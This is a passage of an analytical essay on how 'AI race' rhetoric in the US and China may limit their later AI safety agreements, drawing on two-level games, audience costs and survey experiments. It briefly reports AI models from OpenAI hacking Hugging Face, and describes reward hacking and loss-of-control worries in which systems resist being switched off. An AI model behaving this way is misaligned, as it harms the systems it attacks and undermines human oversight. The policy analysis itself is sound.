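# How domestic talk of a technology race limits later cooperation on AI safety

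## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians and company executives commonly describe the rivalry between them as a race that one country will win. The two governments have also started to negotiate over AI's dangers. Both things happened in the same week of September 2026. On the 20th, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed to Beijing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). On the 24th, hours before a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported.

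The claim is that what leaders, legislators, companies and state media say at home about a technology race limits the AI safety agreements their governments can reach later. This is easy to confuse with a claim about the effects of racing itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an actual race to build machines more capable than people would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether talk of a race does harm of its own, since countries can race without saying so or talk about a race that neither is running. Rendall and colleagues do connect talk to conduct at one point. They doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

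### Race, war and shared risk

Framing an issue means emphasizing some of its features and leaving out others, so that listeners favor one definition of the problem and one kind of remedy. The two countries compete over AI, commercially and militarily, and they also face dangers from it that neither can contain alone. A speaker who mentions only one of these facts has framed the subject without saying anything false.

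The race frame describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side wins and the other loses. For example, Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The war frame describes the same rivalry as a conflict or a fight for survival, in which compromise looks like surrender. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, titled a June 2024 essay "The free world must prevail". Rendall and colleagues recount that one of his fears was that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could make totalitarian rule permanent. Much American language falls between the race and war frames. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that matches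 people at most cognitive tasks, combining the language of a race with a reference to the wartime atomic bomb program.

The shared-risk frame describes AI accidents, misuse or loss of control as dangers to both rivals. Bessent used it on 20 September when he said, "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats." In the next sentence he called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Speeches by Bessent, and probably by most officials whose job is to negotiate, are therefore hard to sort into race speeches and shared-risk speeches.

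The war frame implies a worse defeat than the race frame does, and a simple calculation shows why that could affect safety. Suppose a government believes that racing carries a probability p of losing control of AI, with harm C, while holding back carries a probability q that the rival wins, with harm R. For simplicity, this ignores the danger from the rival's own AI. Racing then looks better whenever p × C is smaller than q × R, which means whenever p is smaller than q × R/C. If q is one half, an official who thinks defeat a tenth as bad as losing control will accept a risk of up to 5%, while one who thinks the two equally bad will accept up to 50%. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could push officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".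 The calculation is not evidence that language has any effect. Framing matters here only if it raises R in the minds of officials or voters, rather than reflecting a fear of defeat they already had.

### Why a government would cooperate with a rival at all

Some AI dangers, most plainly accidents, cross borders whoever causes them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Roytburg (2026) mentions the episode in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, an account of the September diplomacy. Both companies operate in the United States, but if the victim had been a Chinese ministry or bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly, with little information, whether the American government had ordered the attack. An alert line is meant for that situation.

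Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a misread incident is more dangerous with AI than with older weapons. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. A cyberattack may already have compromised one side without its knowledge. In a crisis, both sides could believe they had a good chance of winning, and leaders would have to sort through large amounts of machine-generated data under time pressure.

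Misuse is another reason to cooperate. Analysts told ABC News that AI-assisted terrorist attacks could endanger both countries. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Loss of control is the most disputed of the dangers and has the largest stakes. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues worry that a much more capable system could keep doing this despite human resistance, and that people might no longer be able to switch it off. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the American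 and Chinese governments each have a reason to want the other to be good at safety, since an out-of-control system from either country would harm people in the other. They therefore think joint safety research might succeed where limits on AI fail, because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first will know how to control it.

The obstacle is that, by the same account, developers can build powerful AI faster and more easily if they disregard its safety. A government that slows down therefore bears the disadvantage immediately but shares the benefit with its rival. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Her explanation depends on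 the governments' interests as much as on what they say, so a good test of the claim has to separate the effects of the two.

### Four depths of agreement

"Cooperation" can mean a meeting or an inspection regime. The depth of an agreement is how much it binds, and four levels are enough for the comparisons that follow:

- Talks: officials exchange views, and neither government promises more than another meeting.
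- Stated principles: both governments declare what they will or will not do, and neither can check the other.
- Incident alerts and exchange of test methods: each government gives the other information that it would otherwise keep to itself.
- Verified limits: each government accepts a ceiling on what it builds or deploys, and a way for the other to confirm that it has kept to it.

The agreements of autumn 2026 reach the third level on paper. The Washington summit produced an incident channel for alerts and the SI Dialogue, a series of talks on AI's risks and benefits ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). In November the governments also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.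 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Until officials settle those details, the channel is closer to a promise to talk than to a working alert system.

At Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed on the principle that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Talks have even less lasting effect. China's commerce ministry described the September 2026 meeting in New York as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials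 had met on the subject in Geneva in 2024.

The United States and China have no verified limits on AI. Amodei asked the Security Council for systems that would let governments verify one another's commitments, and others have called for a worldwide halt to the most advanced development. Rendall and colleagues doubt either would be simple. States might refuse the monitoring, and better algorithms may eventually let many groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors would struggle to detect.

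An agreement's depth, meaning the strength of its promises, is different from its usefulness. A telephone line that prevents one war is more useful than an elaborate treaty on a minor matter. Analysts who saw no major breakthrough in the Washington summit still thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Depth is also different from scope, since an agreement with strong promises can still be narrow if it leaves out the subject the parties care about most. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Washington kept its export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, out of its September proposal, though Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week.

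The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which match almost phrase for phrase except that the American text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI". Each government could publish the version that suited its audience at home. The difference did no visible damage to the deal, which is weak evidence against the claim that domestic language always gets in the way of cooperation.

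### Three versions of the claim

People who say that race talk harms cooperation may mean that it prevents talks, makes agreements shallower, or makes them fragile. Different evidence would settle each claim, and the September contrast shows why they need separating. Roytburg reads it as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. The episode is a counterexample to the claim that race talk prevents talks, but it fits rather well with the claim that race talk makes agreements shallow, since Bessent offered an alert and not a limit.

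The claim that race talk prevents cooperation is false in its strict form, since the two governments set up the SI Dialogue in the same month that Trump was telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. A looser form could still hold, in which race talk might make meetings rarer or later. Evidence for it would include records of officials cancelling or postponing talks because they feared the reaction at home, and long gaps that follow a surge of hostile language and have no other evident cause. Talks that open at the height of the rhetoric count against it, as would evidence that governments are more willing to meet when they think they are winning. Bessent offered some evidence of this kind in May 2026, when he doubted that there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most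 Powerful Models*. His remark deserves modest weight because it comes from one official speaking on American television, where he had reason to say his country was ahead.

The claim that race talk makes agreements shallower is harder to test, because it depends on what governments would have signed if they had talked differently. The best evidence would be a proposal that negotiators on both sides favoured but one side dropped because legislators or the press would have called it surrender. Evidence that race talk lowers public support for verified limits but not for negotiations would also help. However, governments may avoid deep agreements for reasons that a change in language would not affect, such as military secrecy or the difficulty of inspecting software.

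Differences between Trump's and Xi's public language can help test the claim. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If public language determined how deep agreements go, Beijing should be more willing than Washington to accept inspection. If Beijing also refuses it, interests look like the better explanation. This test is imperfect because what leaders say at a summit may differ from what officials and newspapers tell the public at home.

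An agreement is fragile if a government abandons it, or quietly stops using it, when domestic politics turns against it. Evidence for this version of the claim would include a successor who withdraws while calling the deal weak, or a hotline that goes unanswered during a quarrel over something else. The incident channel would be evidence against it if it survived a change of president or a crisis over Taiwan. As of early December 2026, the channel is only about two months old, so that autumn's agreements are too new to show whether they are fragile, and older arms control agreements matter more as evidence.

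All three versions of the claim face the problem that rivalry can cause both harsh rhetoric and a failure to cooperate. When relations worsen, politicians speak more harshly and negotiators concede less, even if the speeches have no effect on the negotiations. Experiments avoid this problem by changing only the wording, but they measure opinions, not whether states reach agreements. Historical comparisons examine real agreements, but there are few of them, and no two cases differ only in rhetoric. Memoirs and archives can show that a negotiator gave up an option for fear of the reaction at home, though former officials have reasons to blame Congress or the press for their own reluctance. The claim deserves confidence to the extent that these kinds of evidence agree.

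### Chronology, 2017 to November 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
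- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme.
- July 2025: The White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, the first US president to do so in nine years, as Fudan University (2026) notes.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent proposes an AI incident notification mechanism to Chinese officials in New York.
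- 25–26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, both governments announce the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.
- 10 November 2026: Bessent sets out plans for the channel in a New York speech, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account on the 20th, agree to keep humans involved in military AI decisions.

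## How can words used at home limit what a government can agree abroad?

Any government that bargains with a rival also needs consent at home, from legislators, ministries, companies or voters. Most explanations of how domestic language limits foreign agreements start from this fact. Scholars developed them to explain trade talks, military crises and the Cold War, and some fit a rivalry over AI better than others.

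### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game played at two levels. At Level I, negotiators from two governments reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator takes it home, where the people whose consent is needed accept or reject it. Their consent can come through any formal or informal process needed to approve the deal or carry it out, not only a vote in parliament, and the people with a say may belong to interest groups, government agencies or an army.

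A country's win-set is the set of all Level I (international) agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no decision. Both countries have to accept identical terms, so neither can amend the text alone. A deal is therefore possible only where their win-sets overlap, which is less likely when the sets are small. Before the Falklands war, one capital or the other rejected several tentative Anglo-Argentine agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam argues that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

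Words used at home can shrink a government's win-set, the range of agreements that people at home would accept. People compare a proposed deal with having no deal, so they accept fewer agreements if they think failure would do them little harm. A speaker who describes AI only as a race to win leaves out the accidents that an agreement might prevent, which makes failure seem less harmful. Public argument also brings in groups that worry less about failure. Putnam thinks this reduced both sides' room to negotiate over the Panama Canal, and he gives it as one reason why professional diplomats value secrecy.

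Putnam comes closest to the claim about race talk when he discusses negotiators who whip up support to look firm. One of his examples is talk of a "missile gap", the alarm in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. He warns that such tactics may have "irreversible effects on constituents' attitudes" and make a later compromise harder to ratify. He offers this as a possibility and cites a study of labour negotiations, so it is a plausible hypothesis about states rather than a finding.

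Doubt about ratification can hurt negotiations before any vote. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to cheat, from involuntary defection, in which a sincere negotiator cannot deliver because people at home refuse. Partners who fear involuntary defection ask for more in return or decline to sign. If Chinese officials concluded from American speeches that no president could get verified limits on AI through Congress, they would have little reason to offer limits of their own, even if they trusted the president.

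The theory's main weakness is that nobody can observe a win-set directly. Negotiators have an incentive to understate their own, and they judge foreign politics badly. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, most American officials failed to notice that the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the policy he appeared to resist. An analyst can therefore explain almost any failed negotiation afterwards by saying that the win-set was too small. Sometimes the obstacle is instead the leader. Putnam reports that perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate in 1919 favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them.

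### An invented legislature

Putnam noticed that some people oppose international agreements more or less whatever the terms, while others decide on the terms. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, and an invented example makes it easier to see. Suppose that a legislature accepts a deal of depth d if

6√d − k·d ≥ F

Here d measures how much the deal binds on a continuous scale, with made-up units that do not correspond to the four levels of depth described earlier. The safety benefit, 6√d, grows with depth but more slowly as the deal gets deeper. Legislators expect a competitive loss of k from each unit of depth. F is the penalty a legislator faces for dealing with the rival at all, even if the deal binds very little.

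When k = 2 and F = 0, the condition becomes 6√d ≥ 2d, or √d ≤ 3, so any deal with a depth up to 9 passes. If legislators come to believe that each unit of depth harms them more, and k rises to 3, the condition becomes √d ≤ 2 and the maximum depth falls to 4. Shallow deals still pass because the extra loss per unit adds up to little over a few units.

If k returns to 2 and F rises to 4, deals with depths from 1 to 4 pass. The net benefit is just enough at both ends of that range, at 6 − 2 = 4 for depth 1 and 12 − 8 = 4 for depth 4. A deal of depth 9 fails, but so does a modest deal of depth ¼, whose net benefit is only 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The highest possible net benefit is 4.5, at a depth of 2.25, so no deal passes once F reaches 5.

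| Loss per unit of depth (k) | Penalty for dealing with the rival (F) | Depths that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Up to 9 |
| 3 | 0 | Up to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 | None |
| 3 | 4 | None |

Raising k removes deep deals, while raising F removes shallow ones too. The race frame mainly raises k, because it leads people to ask how much ground each concession would lose. The war frame mainly raises F, because it makes any deal look like surrender. An observer can't tell from the ceiling alone which has changed, since it is 4 both when k is 3 and F is 0 and when k is 2 and F is 4. They would have to check whether the legislature also refuses shallow steps such as meetings. Raising either k to 3 or F to 4 leaves some deals available, but doing both leaves none.

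Language can also make agreement easier. If the shared-risk frame persuaded legislators to value safety more, raising the 6 to an 8, then depths from about 0.6 to 10.4 would pass even with k = 2 and F = 5. Like the earlier calculation about the risks of racing, this one is not evidence that speeches have this effect.

### Promises that leaders make in public

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader repeatedly decides whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, or political penalties at home, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon used this to explain how threats become believable: because these costs discourage bluffing, a leader who threatens in public has probably decided to fight.

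*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains how, in audience cost theory, a threat can trap the leader who makes it. A government that did not care enough about an issue to fight over it may have enough reason to fight once it has made a threat, because its reputation is at stake. Applied to AI, the theory would suggest that a president who has promised to win the race suffers politically for accepting a limit. The theory fits this case only loosely, because it mostly concerns specific threats during a crisis, and "we will win" is a general promise made long before one.

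Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders avoid threats that commit them to a course of action, and they usually leave a loophole in the threats they do make. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins with AI wins" leaves one too, because it does not specify what would count as losing, and he could describe almost any agreement as a win. Voters also care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. They may resent a national humiliation, but they would resent it whether or not their leader had made a threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by a democracy also do not seem to reason about its domestic audience in the way audience-cost theory requires.

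The 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the Nile, shows why evidence that public statements constrain governments is hard to interpret. The British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought this had locked it into its position. But before the publication, the public was already furious at the French, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. Clear proof of audience costs would need a public that opposed a threat and then punished its leader for failing to carry it out. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear-cut case.

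The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), after examining about a dozen great-power crises. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect punishment avoid making empty threats, so there are few punishments for historians to find. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats and historians can look at what happened to them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* uses statistics to estimate audience costs country by country, and finds that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and a history of rivalry all affect them.

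On this evidence, a president could probably retreat from race talk with less political damage than Fearon's model implies, unless voters already wanted a hard line. If they did, their views about China, rather than the broken promise, would limit the president. Race talk would then matter mainly by making voters more hawkish.

### Arguments that leave no acceptable reply

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization begins when a speaker with some authority declares that something people value, usually the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and that the danger justifies measures outside the normal rules, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, in which people weigh trade-offs and compromise.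 The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

If AI were securitized, officials would stop weighing the risks and benefits of each exchange with China. Sharing a method for testing dangerous models, for instance, would look like handing secrets to an enemy, even if better tests would make both countries safer. In the example of the invented legislature, securitization raises F.

Critics have long complained that securitization theory is vague about which audience has to accept the claim of a threat, and how an observer could tell that it had. The Cold War is also an awkward case for any strong version of the theory, because both superpowers treated nuclear weapons as a matter of survival and still signed treaties limiting them. The threat also doesn't have to be another country. A speaker who persuades people that uncontrolled AI endangers humanity has securitized AI too, and this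 might make cooperation with a rival seem justified as an exceptional measure.

Krebs and Jackson (2007) argue in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* that rhetoric matters in politics but that persuasion is a poor explanation of how, partly because observers cannot see what people privately believe. They instead propose rhetorical coercion, in which a politician argues before an audience in terms it already accepts. An opponent can dispute those terms or what follows from them, but one who has no reply the audience would tolerate gives way without being convinced.

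A senator might privately favour verified limits on AI but have often said that the country must win the race. If a colleague asks why the United States should slow down for China, the senator's past statements make the question hard to answer. Race language can therefore matter even when the people using it do not believe it. The senator will often have a reply, though, and could say that an American accident would lose the race or that inspection would hold China back too. A senator who gives way may also be responding to donors or polls rather than to past statements, and an outside observer would struggle to tell the difference.

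### Coalitions, laws and offices

Race language may also last because it holds political allies together. Jack Snyder developed this idea in *Myths of Empire* (1991) to explain why great powers take on more enemies than they can handle. Groups with narrow interests trade support, so each gets the policy it cares most about. In Germany before 1914, industrialists and the navy got a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonized Russia. Few of them would have chosen to antagonize both countries, but their bargain did. To justify the combined policy to everyone else, the coalition needed a story about national danger.

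In the last step, some leaders repeat the race story until they believe it, and younger officials learn it as fact. Even a leader who still knows better may find that voters and colleagues now believe it too firmly to give it up. An AI company that wants lighter regulation, an agency that wants a bigger budget and a legislator who wants a chip factory in the district could all support the story without wanting a quarrel with China.

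By Snyder's reasoning, the danger is greatest where a few concentrated groups share power, and smaller in democracies, where the voters who bear the burden can object. But he applied a version of the argument to the United States in the early Cold War, when politicians who put Europe first traded support with those who put Asia first. A more basic difficulty is that a threat story can serve somebody's interest and still be true, so a historian who calls it a myth has to show what a careful observer would have believed at the time.

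Policies can become locked in even when no one holds false beliefs. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explained why political choices become harder to reverse over time. People build careers and businesses around a new rule or office, and they defend it. If legislators pass a restriction while alarmed about a rival, removing it takes a new majority, which may be hard to assemble even after the alarm has faded.

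Law can bind a negotiator more tightly than opinion does. A president can usually arrange talks or an alert line without a Senate vote, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Putnam concluded that American institutions reduce the scope for international cooperation and make other governments warier of dealing with Washington. But legislatures can repeal laws, officials can waive them, and agencies can reassign their staff. An office that a government created to help beat China at AI might employ the experts that a joint safety programme would need.

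### What the rival hears

Rival governments also hear the speeches that politicians make for voters at home. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why that might matter even if neither country intends to attack. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The others cannot be sure of its motives, so they arm as well, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

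AI comes close to that worst case in at least one respect. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and an outsider who looks at the model cannot tell which the owner intends. When officials can learn so little about intentions from equipment, they may rely more on what the other side says. An American speech about winning could then lead China to expect the worst and spend accordingly.

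Snyder and Borghard draw on work by Jervis showing that people tend to see the other side as more unified than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character more than by the pressures on it. Officials in Beijing may therefore mistake a member of Congress's primary campaign speech for a statement of national purpose. Officials in Washington could misread an aggressive article in a Chinese newspaper in the same way.

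Hostile words can also make it politically harder for a rival's leaders to accept a deal. *A Preference for War* (2024) presents evidence that belligerent talk by a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed by the foreigner, which gives the other side's leaders more political reason to prefer war. It also finds that leaders are sometimes most popular when they split a disputed good equally, so hostile talk may make a deal that would have seemed fair look like submission. In Putnam's terms, one country's domestic language shrinks the other country's win-set, the range of agreements that would win enough support at home. Putnam noted that foreign pressure could produce a backlash, especially when it came from an adversary, but he expected this to be uncommon because governments would avoid pressure that backfired. That reasoning does not cover politicians who are speaking to their own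 voters and are not concerned with the effect abroad.

Governments employ diplomats and analysts to separate campaign talk from policy. They can also watch budgets, data centres and chip rules, which are harder to fake than a speech. Chinese officials who already wanted to build faster could quote American speeches as an excuse, so the quotations would be weak evidence of their reasons.

### When tough talk makes a deal easier

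Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, explains that the hawk's advantage arises because voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do. If a dove, a leader who generally favours compromise, proposes a deal with a rival, voters cannot tell whether conditions are right or the leader simply likes deals. A hawk prefers confrontation, so voters assume that a hawk would propose a deal only if it were clearly in the national interest. Diplomacy may also win votes for a hawkish party by moving its leader toward the political centre, a point Goldfien credits to Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*.

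In the invented legislature, a hawk's support for a deal lowers both k and F. Legislators infer that the competitive loss must be small, which reduces k, and they can vote for the deal without seeming soft, which reduces F. But this advantage depends on the leader's own reputation. Race talk by commentators and members of Congress raises k and F without giving the president any extra credibility, unless the president is also known as a hawk and decides to use that reputation to make a deal.

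Goldfien argues that leaders in countries without competitive elections have less need to convince the public, so a dove there can act on a sincere wish for better relations. Party or military elites may be able to remove such a leader, but they usually know foreign affairs well and learn little from a hawk's endorsement. His two cases are the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev and the Egyptian-Israeli peace of the late 1970s. Menachem Begin's hawkish reputation helped him win support in Israel, while Anwar Sadat, whom Egyptian voters could not easily remove, was free to make bold offers. Because both cases ended in agreement, they help explain how an elected hawk and an unelected dove can make peace, but they are not evidence of how often such pairings fail.

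If Goldfien is right, tough talk about AI might help an American president win domestic support for a deal with China, but Chinese leaders would gain little from talking tough. But Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face disadvantages abroad that offset their advantage at home. A rival that has heard years of hostile speeches has reason to suspect that such a gesture is a trick. Hawks are also, by definition, less eager to seek an agreement.

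Putnam also argues that hard-line politics at home can win a negotiator better terms. A negotiator with a small win-set, the range of deals acceptable at home, can say, truthfully or not, that people at home would reject anything more generous. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam gives the example of two sides dividing a fixed gain. If one side raises the minimum it can accept at home, the worst outcomes for that side are ruled out and the remaining deals favour it. If it raises the minimum too far, the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap and the negotiators are deadlocked.

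*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dove wins more concessions when hawks are waiting to take over, because the other country would prefer to keep the dove in office. Race talk by an opposition party could therefore help a moderate government get better terms from China. It might also produce a deeper agreement. If Congress would reject any limit on AI without inspections, an American negotiator could demand inspections more convincingly. Beijing would find this tactic harder to use, since Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can less credibly claim that domestic pressure prevents them from accepting a bad deal.

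### What each mechanism predicts

Most of these theories could explain a failed negotiation, so a failure is poor evidence for any one of them. Who blocked the deal, and at what stage, is more useful evidence because the theories differ on those points. Evidence for Putnam's theory would include terms that negotiators abandoned because of opposition at home, while evidence for lock-in would include restrictions that survive a change of tone. The hawk's advantage implies that an outspoken critic of China could get a deal approved that a more conciliatory president could not.

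| Mechanism | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Win-set | Negotiators drop terms that both governments wanted, because they expect legislators or voters to refuse them | Legislators would have accepted terms that the leader rejected |
| Audience costs | A leader who breaks a clear public promise loses support, even among people who disliked the promise | Voters forgive the retreat, or punish only a policy they already opposed |
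| Securitization | Once an audience accepts that survival is at stake, officials turn to secret or emergency procedures and stop weighing compromises | Officials keep bargaining while they use the language of survival |
| Rhetorical coercion | Politicians who privately favour a deal oppose it in public, because they have no acceptable answer to the charge of helping the rival | Politicians defend the deal in terms that their audience accepts |
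| Coalitions that believe their own story | Groups with different aims repeat the same threat story, and officials later treat it as fact in private papers | Private assessments stay independent of the public story |
| Lock-in | Restrictions remain after leaders soften their language | Legislators repeal the restrictions, or officials waive them, soon after the language changes |
| The rival overhearing | The rival's plans change after hostile speeches, with no change in the speaker's budgets or weapons | The rival's officials discount the speeches and respond only to budgets, weapons and rules |
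| Hawk's advantage | Where voters choose the leader, the same deal wins more support when a hawk proposes it | A dove wins as much support for the same deal |
| Narrow win-set as a bargaining asset | The government with the stricter legislature gets better terms, up to the point where talks collapse | The stricter legislature brings no better terms |

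## Do experiments show that race language changes what people will accept?

Several explanations of how domestic talk constrains a government depend on how citizens react, which researchers can test directly with survey experiments. They write versions of a story that differ in one detail, assign them to respondents at random and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the answers can be attributed to that detail. But respondents spend only a few minutes on an invented situation and never have to live with their choice.

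### Leaders who back down

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments to look for the audience costs that Fearon's model assumes. American respondents read that one country had invaded another. Depending on the version, the president either stayed out or threatened to intervene and then backed down, after only a verbal threat, a display of force, or combat with or without American deaths. Respondents disapproved more of the president who backed down than of the one who stayed out, and the gap grew with the level of escalation. A vague promise to win the AI race is a weaker commitment than any of these threats, so softening it would probably draw less disapproval than abandoning even a verbal threat.

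A leader who makes an empty threat, unlike one who stays out, has both threatened force and broken a promise. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the punishment for inconsistency from the punishment for belligerence. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people disapprove of a president who stays out and 45% disapprove of one who threatens and retreats. If 6 points of the 15-point difference come from people who disliked the threat itself, only 9 are due to the retreat.

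Kertzer and Brutger also found that how much support a leader loses varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Hawkish citizens tend to dislike inconsistency, while dovish citizens tend to dislike belligerence. A president with hawkish supporters therefore stands to lose more support by dropping race talk, and one with dovish supporters may lose support just by using it.

*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, raises another doubt. It argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so they disapprove of a leader who reverses course whether or not the issue is foreign policy. This is a serious problem for theories about a country's reputation, but it matters less here because voters may punish a reversal on AI whatever their reason. However, real voters seldom see the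 promise and the reversal side by side, as respondents do.

Party loyalty may not protect a president either. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump. Their respondents had not yet seen him change course in office.

### A hawk who makes peace with China

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2018) tested the hawk's advantage in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, who in 2027 faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The story described Richards as a hawk to some respondents and as a dove to others. In half the stories the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half nothing changed.

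The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. With roughly 300 people in each of the four groups compared, the margin of error on that advantage is about 11 points either way, so the true figure could be half as large. Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both kinds of president lost support, and the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost it. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reports support for both of Goldfien's explanations, that voters trust a hawk's deal more and that the hawk appears to move toward the centre.

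This is the best experimental evidence that tough talk can help a later agreement. But the experiment varied the president's reputation, which comes from votes, appointments and past crises as well as speeches. Even the hawk lost 12 points at first. The gesture was also one-sided, whereas an incident channel or an exchange of test methods would require action from both governments, so either kind of president might lose less support over a real AI deal. In 2018 the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz were sceptical that Trump in particular had a hawk's advantage in dealing with North Korea.

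### War metaphors

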